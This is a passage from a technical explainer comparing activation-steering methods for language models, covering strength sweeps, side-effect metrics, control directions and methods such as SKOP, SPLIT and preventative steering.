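All these rules apply one fixed strength or range to every prompt, but in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the best strength varies by prompt.

How much this matters seems to depend on the task. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared a fixed strength with one that a small trained component calculates from the current activation. They tuned each method on ten examples per task and tested it on 50 new prompts, in four models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. These are average success rates for five of their eleven tasks, in per cent:

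| Task | Fixed strength | Strength that varies with context |
|---|---|---|
| Ornate vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Solutions in C++ | 57.0 | 62.5 |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 43.3 | 65.0 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 42.0 | 76.0 |

A fixed strength was enough for tone and vocabulary, which need about the same steering strength throughout the text. It did much worse on translation and mathematics. These results are averages across models that differed widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points on mathematics for both methods.

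The comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt. The fixed method used one coefficient for all layers, while the other learned a separate rule for each layer, so some of the gain may come from better strengths at each layer. Hsu and colleagues also tested an earlier method that adjusts steering strength to context but scales every layer by the same coefficient. In Qwen2.5 7B, it averaged 67.7 per cent across all eleven tasks, against 65.1 for a fixed strength and 86.5 for their own method, so varying the strength with context was not enough by itself to match their method.

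Fan and colleagues took the strength that had worked best for a concept on training prompts and reused it on new ones. This succeeded significantly less often than searching for a strength separately for each prompt. However, the search could try up to 20 strengths and stop at the first answer the judge accepted, so some of its extra successes would come from having more attempts, even if every prompt had the same ideal strength.

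A strength that changes with the prompt is also harder to validate with a benchmark. With a fixed strength, the benchmark score applies to the strength users will get. With a varying strength, benchmark questions may trigger weak steering and real conversations strong steering, so the model could score well because it was hardly steered during the test.

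## What does a whole sweep show that a single setting hides?

Suppose an experimenter tests two steering methods at three strengths each and scores target effect and capability loss in points:

| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: effect | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Method A: loss | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Method B: effect | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Method B: loss | 1 | 3 | 12 |

At an effect of 50, the model loses 6 points with A and 12 with B, so A is better there. If a user will accept a loss of only 3 points, B is better, with an effect of 45 compared with about 32 for A (by linear interpolation between its first two settings). The curves cross at a loss of about 5.4 points, where both methods give an effect of about 46, so B is better below that loss and A above it.

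A study with one setting per method would produce only one of these results. Sprejer and colleagues, for example, tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so their results can't show how a weaker setting compares with prompting.

### Twenty-three methods, at every strength

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* uses a test suite called SteerScope to compare whole curves for 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models. Nineteen methods change activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompt and two kinds of retraining. Eighteen methods have an adjustable strength, and all but one of those ran at 14 strengths. The targets were 500 concepts from a catalogue of sparse-autoencoder features. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

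Of the suite's 15 metrics, one is the concept rating, three measure how well the steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data, and eleven measure side effects. Two of these eleven are judge ratings of fluency and of relevance to the user's instruction. Five come from multiple-choice tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA, SuperGLUE (language understanding) and two scores from BBQ, a test of social bias. The other four are based on written answers: accuracy on easy mathematics problems, IFEval, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

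For each metric, the experimenters calculate

degradation = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the scale

and reverse the sign where a lower score is better. The composite side-effect score is the plain average of the eleven degradations. If fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its scale of 0 to 2, for example, the degradation is 0.2, which adds about 0.018 to the composite.

A composite of 0.12 could mean that all eleven metrics fell by 0.12, or that four fell by 0.33 and seven stayed level. Gains on one metric also cancel losses on another, and some gains may come from the model breaking. Gibberish contains no usable harmful advice, and a model that answers at random shows little bias, so up to three of the metrics could improve as the output breaks down. Accuracy losses are also limited because guessing still gets some answers right. A model that scores 60 per cent on a four-option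 test and then starts guessing loses only 0.35. Even a broken model would therefore have a composite far below 1, so 0.12 is a more serious loss than it seems.

### Why no activation method beat prompting

For most adjustable methods, the composite rose along with concept expression. A-PSR, one of the strongest of these methods, learns a steering direction for every layer and a gate that sets the strength for each token. At its selected strength, it raised the concept rating by 1.20 in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composites of 0.11 and 0.12.

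The main baseline was prompting the model to work the concept into its answers, using a prompt written by another language model. At every tested strength where an activation method expressed the concept more than this prompt did, it also had a higher composite. A-PSR reached higher concept ratings than the prompt, but with a higher composite, so both can be on the frontier.

A single combined score gives a different impression. The table shows score changes for the 9-billion-parameter model on English prompts for 50 concepts, with each method at one chosen strength. The last column is the gain in the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency, an average that is low if any of the three is low.

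| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Blunt fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| RePS (a learned direction) | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

A-PSR beats prompting in the last column, but the other columns show that its extra concept expression came with five times the loss of relevance and more than twice the loss of fluency. The blunt prompt is an instruction to bring in the concept even where it makes no sense. It works like a second, stronger setting for prompting, which otherwise has only one point on the plot.

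*Does Steering Break Your Model?* suggests that prompting does well because it uses the model's existing ability to follow instructions. Learned methods get some feedback during training on what the steered model writes, but the difference-of-means method has nothing to limit its side effects. A prompted model can probably also ignore the instruction where it doesn't fit, such as on a multiple-choice question, while a fixed vector changes the activations regardless.

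### What the weights and the single layer leave open

Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, so the experimenters recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8 per cent of the sets for the smaller model and 99.9 per cent for the larger one, no other setting had both higher concept expression and a lower composite than the written prompt. When they drew weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figures fell to 89 and 92 per cent.

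The result therefore hardly depends on the weights, but it shows only that nothing beat the prompt on both counts at once. A method with little effect and almost no damage would also fail to do so. Reweighting also can't make up for a metric the suite lacks, such as the quality of long answers. The models wrote at most 128 tokens for the concept, relevance and fluency ratings.

The composite also hides disagreements between metrics. Some activation methods did better than prompting on particular capabilities. The metrics ranked the methods more consistently in the larger model than in the smaller one, and the ranking by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others.

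The choice of layer is a more serious limitation, because a sweep at one badly chosen layer can make a good method look weak at every strength. Every method that steers a single layer used layer 20, because earlier work on three of the methods had used it. That is about halfway through the larger model but much later in the smaller one. The experimenters also tested a single-layer version of A-PSR. On English prompts, its combined gain was 0.93 in the larger model, compared with 1.18 for the full version. In the smaller model, it was 0.32, compared with 0.95. This suggests that layer 20 is a poor place to steer the smaller model, although the models also differ in size.

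The amount of training data can also reverse a ranking. With 144 training examples per concept, A-PSR had a higher combined gain than the written prompt in both models. In a separate test with 24 examples, the prompt had the higher gain in both, by 1.06 to 0.91 in the larger model. That test reused the strength chosen with the full data, so a new sweep might have narrowed the gap.

A setting chosen in one language may do more damage in another. In the smaller model, difference-of-means steering raised the concept rating by 0.31 in English and by the same average amount in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But the loss of relevance was 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency was 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others. Measuring only the concept rating would have missed that both losses were more than twice as large outside English.

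### Gains at weak strengths

Some weak interventions improved off-target scores. To find out why, the experimenters reversed the steering directions and measured MMLU again in the smaller model. The gains disappeared or turned into losses. If any small disturbance helped, both directions would have raised the score. A curve that slopes at zero strength would produce a gain in only one direction, as in the mismatch described earlier between a model's predictions and a test.

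The paper attributes these gains to an interaction between the steered concept and the tested ability. But the scores are averages over hundreds of concepts, most of them unrelated to exam questions. The gains may instead come from something the vectors share, such as the style of the examples used to compute them. Steering with the average of the vectors would test this.

### A quality cut-off can change the winner

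Some studies report only each method's largest effect among the steering strengths at which the generated text passes a quality cut-off. The cut-off works like a capability budget applied to writing, so the ranking of methods can depend on where it is set.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests this for its own method, CCS, which removes from each steering vector the variation that the target shares with other concepts. For personality traits, the paper normally requires scores of at least 85 out of 100 for fluency and adherence to the prompt. The table shows the average increase in trait scores over the unsteered model, in per cent, across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Linear-AcT transforms the activations at several layers instead of adding a vector, and PCA builds its vector by principal component analysis.

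| Cut-off | 50 | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 37 | 34 | 29 | 29 | 17 |
| Linear-AcT | 26 | 25 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| PCA | 28 | 26 | 22 | 20 | 14 |
| CAA | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 | 18 |

CCS leads at cut-offs up to 85 but is third at 90. The full curves show that this is because Linear-AcT is ahead in a narrow range where the text is nearly perfect and the effect is moderate. CCS is ahead almost everywhere else.

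Linear-AcT's best score rises from 24 to 25 at the cut-off of 90, even though a stricter cut-off only removes options and so should never raise a method's best score. In the Gemma model, no strength of Linear-AcT met this cut-off for one of the five traits, so its average covers only the other four. SEA barely changes the text, but its increase also grew, from 1 to 3 per cent, probably for the same reason. Subtracting the same 2 points from Linear-AcT's score would still leave it ahead of CCS, so the reversal is probably real.

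A stricter cut-off can also widen one method's lead over another. For emotions such as anger and surprise, CCS was 28 points ahead of PCA at a cut-off of 50 and 75 points ahead at 90.

The third test used 50 concepts from AxBench and rated fluency and relevance from 0 to 2. Without a cut-off, CCS raised the score by 404 per cent and Linear-AcT raised it by 198 per cent. With a cut-off of 1.5, the increases were 184 and 138 per cent. At 1.6, CCS raised the score by 91 per cent and PCA by 87 per cent, but only 11 concepts still passed for every method in every model, and none did at 1.7.

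The judge's strictness matters as much as the cut-off. When 23 people rated 296 of the answers, their fluency scores averaged 0.33 higher than the judge model's. That gap is larger than the difference between a cut-off of 1.5, where CCS clearly leads, and one of 1.7, where no concept passes for every method. A more lenient judge could therefore produce a different ranking at the same cut-off.

### Comparing vectors that do equal damage

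A sweep's curve shows how large a vector's steering effect is relative to the loss of general capability it causes. The curve doesn't show whether the effect comes from the trait the vector is supposed to represent, because a large push in any direction might change a model's answers. Comparing the vector with control directions can test this.

Raj compared the 109 settings from his frontier with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind per setting:

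- **Random:** A random direction of the same length as the real vector.
- **Label-shuffled:** A vector built from the same pairs of examples, except that a coin toss decides which member of each pair counts as positive.
- **Divergence-matched:** A random direction at whatever strength gives the same KL divergence as the real vector on 48 prompts about other behaviours.

A random vector of the same length may have less effect than the real one just because it barely disturbs the model. The divergence-matched control makes the two vectors' side effects about equal, so any remaining difference comes from their directions.

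The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124 on held-out questions. The results for the controls were:

| Control | Average gain | Settings where the real vector clearly beat the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 | 96% |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 72% |
| Divergence-matched | 0.003 | 84% |

"Clearly" here means above the 97.5th percentile of the 20 controls. General disturbance therefore explains almost none of the average effect. But the label-shuffled vectors were harder to beat than the random ones, though both had average effects close to zero.

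Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) offer an explanation in *SteerCheck*. (They are not the Luo and colleagues who repaired steered activations with a diffusion model.) Swapping the two members of a pair reverses the sign of their difference. If every pair had exactly the same difference, d, the shuffled average would be some multiple of d, and rescaling it to full length would give exactly d or −d. The "control" would then be either the real vector or its opposite, and averaging over many controls would give about zero.

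Real pairs differ from one another, so the overlap is only partial. Its typical size is approximately

A = (typical length of a pair's difference along the average direction) / (typical full length of a pair's difference)

where "typical" means root mean square. A is 1 when all the pairs agree and smaller when they scatter. It predicts the standard deviation of the cosine between the shuffled vectors and the real one. For a vector against sycophancy in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the spread was between 0.44 and 0.92. Using more pairs does not automatically reduce it. Some of Raj's shuffled vectors probably pointed partly along the real ones, which would explain the 72 per cent.

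### How specific is the real vector?

Luo and colleagues also measured how the effect depends on direction when the damage is held constant. They built 960 control directions for Qwen3: 320 random, 320 label-shuffled and 320 from the eight directions in which activations varied most. For each direction, they searched for the strength that gave a divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at the sycophancy scores. They then measured how far steering moved the log-odds towards the non-sycophantic answer on 128 questions.

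| Cosine with the real vector | −0.88 | −0.49 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in log-odds | −3.4 | −0.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

The direction clearly matters, since opposite vectors had opposite effects. But vectors more than 70 degrees away from the real one (a cosine of about 0.3) still produced 73 per cent of its effect. The real vector had a stronger effect than every random direction, but that alone would not show that it is the only direction for sycophancy. Four label-shuffled vectors had a stronger effect than the real one, so it failed the strict statistical test that the researchers had set in advance. All four were similar to the real vector, with cosines above 0.8.

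The random directions averaged 1.12, or 26.5 per cent of the real vector's effect, whereas Raj's random controls had almost no effect. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues steered towards only one goal, so if disturbing the model in any way makes it agree with users less, that counts as success. Raj steered both towards and away from each behaviour, so a general drift would count as a gain in one direction and a loss in the other. The two studies also used different models, scores and amounts of divergence.

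Luo and colleagues gave Qwen3 and a DeepSeek model prompts in which the user was wrong about a fact, and matching prompts in which the user was right. They scored each model in two ways. In all four results, steering moved the model towards the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also moved the model away from the correct answer when the user was right. The model had become more contrary rather than more truthful, but a sweep with only mistaken users would show steady improvement.

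Comparing vectors at one level of divergence is also a single-setting comparison. In theory, four times the divergence should give twice the effect when steering is weak. Luo and colleagues confirmed that divergence grows with the square of steering strength, but the effect did not scale as predicted. A vector's advantage at a divergence of 0.1 might therefore be larger or smaller at 0.4. Sweeping the controls along with the real vector would show whether the advantage changes.

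### What the curves hide

Each point on a curve is usually an average over prompts, so a smoothly rising curve can include prompts on which steering consistently works against the wanted answer. In the Qwen3 experiment, steering raised the log-odds of the wanted answer by 4.2 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 69. But on at least 7 of the 128 questions, it lowered the log-odds by 1.5 or more, cutting the odds to less than a quarter of what they were.

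Averaging over targets causes a similar problem. Suppose one emotion scores 80 at a strength of 1 and 20 at a strength of 3, while another scores 20 and 80. The average is 50 at both strengths, even though each emotion reaches 80 at its best strength. PCA showed a similar pattern in the *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* experiments. Its averaged emotion curve was well below CAA's, but it scored higher when each emotion had its own strength.

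A coarse grid can hide where curves bend or cross. In the opening example, A's effect of 32 at a loss of 3 is an estimate from a straight line between two measured points. If the effect never falls as the loss grows, the true value could be anywhere from 20 to 50, and B might not be better at that loss. Raj tested no strengths between 0 and 0.5, so 0.2 or 0.3 might have been usable in some of the 32 cases where his 1-point budget led to a strength of zero.

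A finer grid makes it more likely that a setting reaches the frontier by luck. SteerScope compared 248 settings in each model, only one of which was the written prompt. The other methods therefore had many chances to beat the prompt by luck, which makes its place on the frontier more convincing.

Full sweeps are rare mainly because they take so much compute. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tests each method on about 47,000 items at one strength, or about 660,000 over 14 strengths, and the whole comparison comes to more than 11 million items per model. To save compute, the paper runs most of the multiple-choice tests on all 500 concepts but the longer written tests on only 50. Each setting therefore has 10,000 MMLU questions but only 1,000 written mathematics problems, even though steering often does more damage to written reasoning.

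## Can a different way of steering get the same effect with less loss?

A new way of steering improves the trade-off only if it causes less capability loss at the same target effect. Suppose ordinary steering gives an effect of 20 points with a loss of 2 at α = 1, and an effect of 40 with a loss of 8 at α = 2. A new method with an effect of 25 and a loss of 3 is no improvement, because ordinary steering at α = 1.25 would give about the same result. The new method causes less loss than ordinary steering at α = 2 only because it steers less strongly.

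In the comparison of 23 methods, no activation method beat a written prompt on both effect and side effects, but one activation method can still be better than another. Four recent proposals change where the vector is added, which tokens receive it, which directions it contains or how it is trained. A fifth steers the model during fine-tuning instead of during use.

### Steering three attention heads

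Each transformer layer adds two outputs to the residual stream, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Attention has parallel heads, 28 per layer in Qwen2.5 7B and 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering the residual stream damages text because the stream mixes the outputs of all earlier layers, so the steering vector also carries unrelated information. So they looked for the place where personas enter the stream.

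They computed difference-of-means vectors at the input and output of each part of each layer. The persona direction in the stream changed gradually at first, then sharply after the attention output of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and stayed stable from there on. Within those layers, they scored each head by the dot product

head score = (head's contribution to the persona vector) · (persona vector of the whole attention output)

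which is high when the head's contribution is large and points the same way as the total. In each model, the same three heads came out on top for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. When they set the output of the high-scoring heads in layer 20 of Qwen to zero, and then did the same in layers 15 and 19, persona scores fell sharply while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable.

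They then swept the steering strength at five sites. For each coherence level from 80 upwards, they took the highest trait score that a site could reach without dropping below that level, and averaged these scores. This holds the loss constant and compares the effect, which is an equally good test. Some of the results for amplifying a persona were:

| Where the vector goes | Humorous, Qwen | Loser, Llama | Hallucinating, Llama |
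|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 40.4 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 45.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 50.6 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 53.8 | 38.5 |
| Three heads plus opposing heads | 41.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 |

Steering the three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama, counting amplification and suppression of each persona separately. Steering the residual stream just after attention did better in the other three Llama conditions, which were amplifying the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas.

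Part of the advantage of steering attention heads over ordinary steering comes from applying the ordinary steering vector at a poor site in the residual stream. Moving that vector from the end of the layer to just after attention more than doubled the hallucination score. Steering the heads still doubled the humour score in Qwen compared with the better of the two residual sites, but it raised the loser score in Llama by only 8 points.

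The gain from steering heads is also mainly in coherence. When Izawa and colleagues amplified harmful personas, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less than steering the heads did. They found similar heads in several layers of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so steering three heads in one layer may not be enough for larger models.

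### Steering only the tokens that fall short

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests two methods that leave some tokens alone. A classifier trained on good and bad answers supplies both a steering direction and a boundary m between the two groups. For each token, the method computes the projection p, which is how far the activation lies along that direction. If p is above m, the token stays as it is. If p is below m, the first method moves it to a fixed target on the good side. The second, which mirrors the token across the boundary, adds

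2α(m − p)

so that tokens far below the boundary move a long way and those just below it hardly move. Here is an invented example with the boundary at 0:

| Projection before steering | −4 | −1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering, adding 3 | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Moving to a target of 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Mirroring with α = 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The experiments gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt telling it to hide its mistakes, or to be dismissive towards upset users, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. A judge scored both traits from 0 to 100. For each method, the experimenters chose the layer and strength with the highest trait score that kept coherence at 90 per cent or more of its level under a good system prompt. They also ran MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, at the same honesty settings. MMLU losses are in percentage points:

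| Method | Honesty | Honesty on MASK | MMLU loss | Compassion | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Ordinary steering | 75 | 77.1 | 13 | 78 | 7 |
| Moving to a target | 77 | 81.2 | 16 | 75 | 4 |
| Mirroring | 62 | 75.5 | 3 | 71 | 0 |

Moving tokens to a target gives no clear improvement for honesty, since both its effect and its loss are slightly larger than ordinary steering's. Mirroring is harder to judge from the main honesty scores, because its effect is 13 points smaller and weaker ordinary steering would also have caused less loss. On MASK, however, mirroring and ordinary steering differ by less than 2 points, and mirroring loses 3 points of MMLU accuracy instead of 13. For compassion, mirroring's effect is about 87 per cent of ordinary steering's. If the loss grows with the square of the strength, ordinary steering reduced to that level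 would still lose about 5 points, while mirroring loses almost none.

As with strengths that vary by prompt, though, mirroring may do well on MMLU because it hardly steers the model during the test. MMLU questions don't instruct the model to lie or be cold, so there is little to correct. This is useful for someone who wants to correct a model only when it misbehaves, but the MMLU score doesn't measure how capable the model is while the correction is active.

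Repetition in long conversations is a better measure of this, because the experimenters measured it under the harmful system prompt. All the methods restored compassion. Over ten turns of compassion steering, however, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 to 18 per cent with ordinary steering, while it stayed stable with mirroring.

On Qwen3.6 27B, mirroring scored higher than ordinary steering for compassion (78 versus 71, both with a coherence of 95) but lower for honesty (54 versus 80, both with a coherence of 93). The paper sweeps the strength of every method, but it compares the methods at their selected settings rather than at equal effect.

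### Keeping attention on the tokens that matter

An attention head decides which earlier tokens to use by comparing a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from each earlier token. The score of token j is q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the list of numbers in each vector, and the head converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. Some methods steer the queries instead of the residual stream. Adding λr to the query, where r is the steering vector and λ the strength, changes token j's score by

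λ(r·kⱼ)/√d

If this change were equal for every token, the attention shares would stay the same, so query steering works only by shifting attention from some tokens to others.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, argue that this shift also causes much of the damage. (This group is separate from the two groups of Luo and colleagues mentioned earlier.) In ordinary text, a head usually places 80 per cent of its attention on a few "focus" tokens. Query steering often moves attention from these to other tokens. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards power-seeking and gave it a problem about a 15-dollar pizza delivery, it replied that the cost of the pizza was not provided. Across 100 such problems from GSM8K, 11 per cent of the steered answers wrongly stated that information was missing.

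The SKOP method records how the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens on 4,000 ordinary examples. It finds the few directions that account for 90 per cent of these differences and removes them from the steering vector. It does this only in the 20 per cent of heads where steering would disturb attention most, and the other heads keep the original vector.

Removing part of a vector makes it shorter, so a smaller loss could just mean weaker steering. Luo and colleagues tested this by shortening the original vectors to the same lengths as SKOP's without changing their directions. These are the results at λ = 4, with TruthfulQA measuring the target effect:

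| Vector | TruthfulQA score | Average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Original | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Original, shortened | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The last two rows have almost the same effect, but the shortened vectors lower accuracy by 36.5 points and SKOP lowers it by 10.3. The lengths are equal, so the difference comes from direction. Of the five approaches, SKOP is the clearest example of a method that improves the tradeoff between steering effect and accuracy.

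A sweep of steering strength on four tasks supports the same conclusion. As strength rose, accuracy fell quickly with the original vectors, nearly to zero for wealth-seeking and corrigibility. It stayed fairly high with SKOP, although SKOP's largest steering effect was slightly smaller. SKOP also helped with long prompts. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens of text and put its answer in quotation marks, it found the fact 88 per cent of the time with SKOP and 73 per cent with ordinary query steering. It also used the quotation marks about twice as often with SKOP.

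The comparison with other kinds of steering is much weaker. Luo and colleagues used one strength per method, chosen to maximise the effect regardless of capability loss, and they applied CAA at every layer instead of the usual one. CAA's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell to 25 per cent, which is about chance. CAA also had a larger effect than SKOP on TruthfulQA (76.8 against 65.9), so a weaker setting might have matched SKOP with far less damage. These results don't show that SKOP beats CAA when CAA's strength is chosen with a sensible limit on capability loss.

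SKOP's advantage also depends on the examples used to find the focus tokens. With the original vectors, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell by 33 points. SKOP reduced this loss to 4 points with a mixed set of examples that included mathematics problems from GSM8K, one of the benchmarks. With only reading comprehension examples, the loss was 17 points.

In a separate test on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, SKOP kept only about 64 per cent of the original vector's effect on power-seeking. Average accuracy fell by 7 points with SKOP and by 44 with the original vector. SKOP's trade-off still looks better, but the test did not compare the two methods at equal effect.

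### Training the vector to protect ordinary answers

Xu and colleagues, who explain the damage by activations leaving the region the model can decode, propose a training method called SPLIT that adds the limit on side effects that difference-of-means vectors lack. It uses the same pairs of answers as their preference and utility scores. If L₊ and L₋ are the negative log-probabilities of the answers with and without the concept, training minimises

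λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

where λ₊, λ₋ and γ are weights. The first two terms keep both answers likely, including the one without the concept, which discourages the vector from making sensible text improbable. The last term rewards a preference for the concept, but only until the gap between the two answers reaches θ. If θ is 5 and the gap is 1, the penalty is 4γ. Once the gap reaches 5, pushing the preference further brings no reward.

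Xu and colleagues compared SPLIT with three other ways of building a vector. On AxBench, a judge rated the concept, fluency and adherence to the instruction from 0 to 2, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the three:

| Method | Gemma, concept | Gemma, combined | Qwen, concept | Qwen, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.16 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary training on examples | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
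| RePS | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.74 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.81 | 1.65 |

Training of any kind accounts for most of the improvement over difference of means. SPLIT's advantage over RePS is small, and in Qwen it is probably noise. The test had eight prompts for each of ten concepts, so the Qwen gap of 0.009 in the combined score amounts to less than one rating point in total across 80 answers.

These scores also don't establish that SPLIT loses less for the same effect. A higher concept score raises the combined score even if fluency does not improve, and the paper does not report fluency separately. When Xu and colleagues used SPLIT to train changes to Gemma's weights instead of a vector, the concept score was higher than with RePS (1.85 against 1.78), but the combined score was slightly lower (1.62 against 1.64). This looks more like the result of a stronger setting than of a better method.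 They report one setting per method and no sweep for SPLIT, and they describe its improvements as "sometimes incremental".

### Steering during fine-tuning

Anthropic's persona vectors paper (2025) introduced preventative steering, which aims to limit the unwanted traits a model picks up from its training data. During fine-tuning, the researchers add a vector that points towards the unwanted trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't have to shift as far towards it to fit the data. The researchers then remove the vector, so the finished model runs without steering. But testing another steering strength requires another training run.

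*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* compares this with ordinary steering at equal effect. Fine-tuning had taught a model new facts but had also made it hallucinate more, and each method was strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level:

| Method | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering while the model answers | 2.0 | 37 |
| Steering during fine-tuning | 1.25 | 79 |

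The two methods use steering coefficients differently, so they are better compared at the same level of hallucination. At equal levels, the model steered during fine-tuning gave more than twice as many correct answers about the new facts as the model steered afterward. Steering during fine-tuning also left MMLU accuracy intact at every coefficient tested, whereas steering the finished model tended to damage its general abilities.

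The announcement of the original work described "little-to-no degradation" on MMLU, but a reader objected that the results for the evil persona did not support this. The reader estimated that a coefficient of 1.0 reduced the evil score from about 90 to 50 per cent, but also reduced MMLU accuracy from about 58 to 50 per cent. That 8-point loss is more than "little-to-no", but it doesn't show that preventative steering is worse than ordinary steering, which might lose more than 8 points when reducing the evil score to the same level.

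One of the authors described a separate test in reply to a different question, whether preventative steering harms a model trained on harmless data. The team fine-tuned a model on correct medical advice while adding the evil vector at a coefficient of 3.0:

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | Medical mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.4 | 12 |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 68.8 | 4 |
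| Fine-tuned with steering | 72.3 | 4 |

Here, the steered model learned as much about medicine and avoided the 3.6-point loss that fine-tuning otherwise caused. But this preliminary test does not resolve the objection, because the training data contained no evil behaviour to suppress. The test measures the capability loss from steering as a precaution, not the loss for a given reduction in evil. The unsteered models also started from very different MMLU scores, 68.8 per cent in this test and about 58 in the reader's example. Settling the dispute would require comparing MMLU accuracy under the two kinds of steering at the same evil score, on the data that made the model evil.
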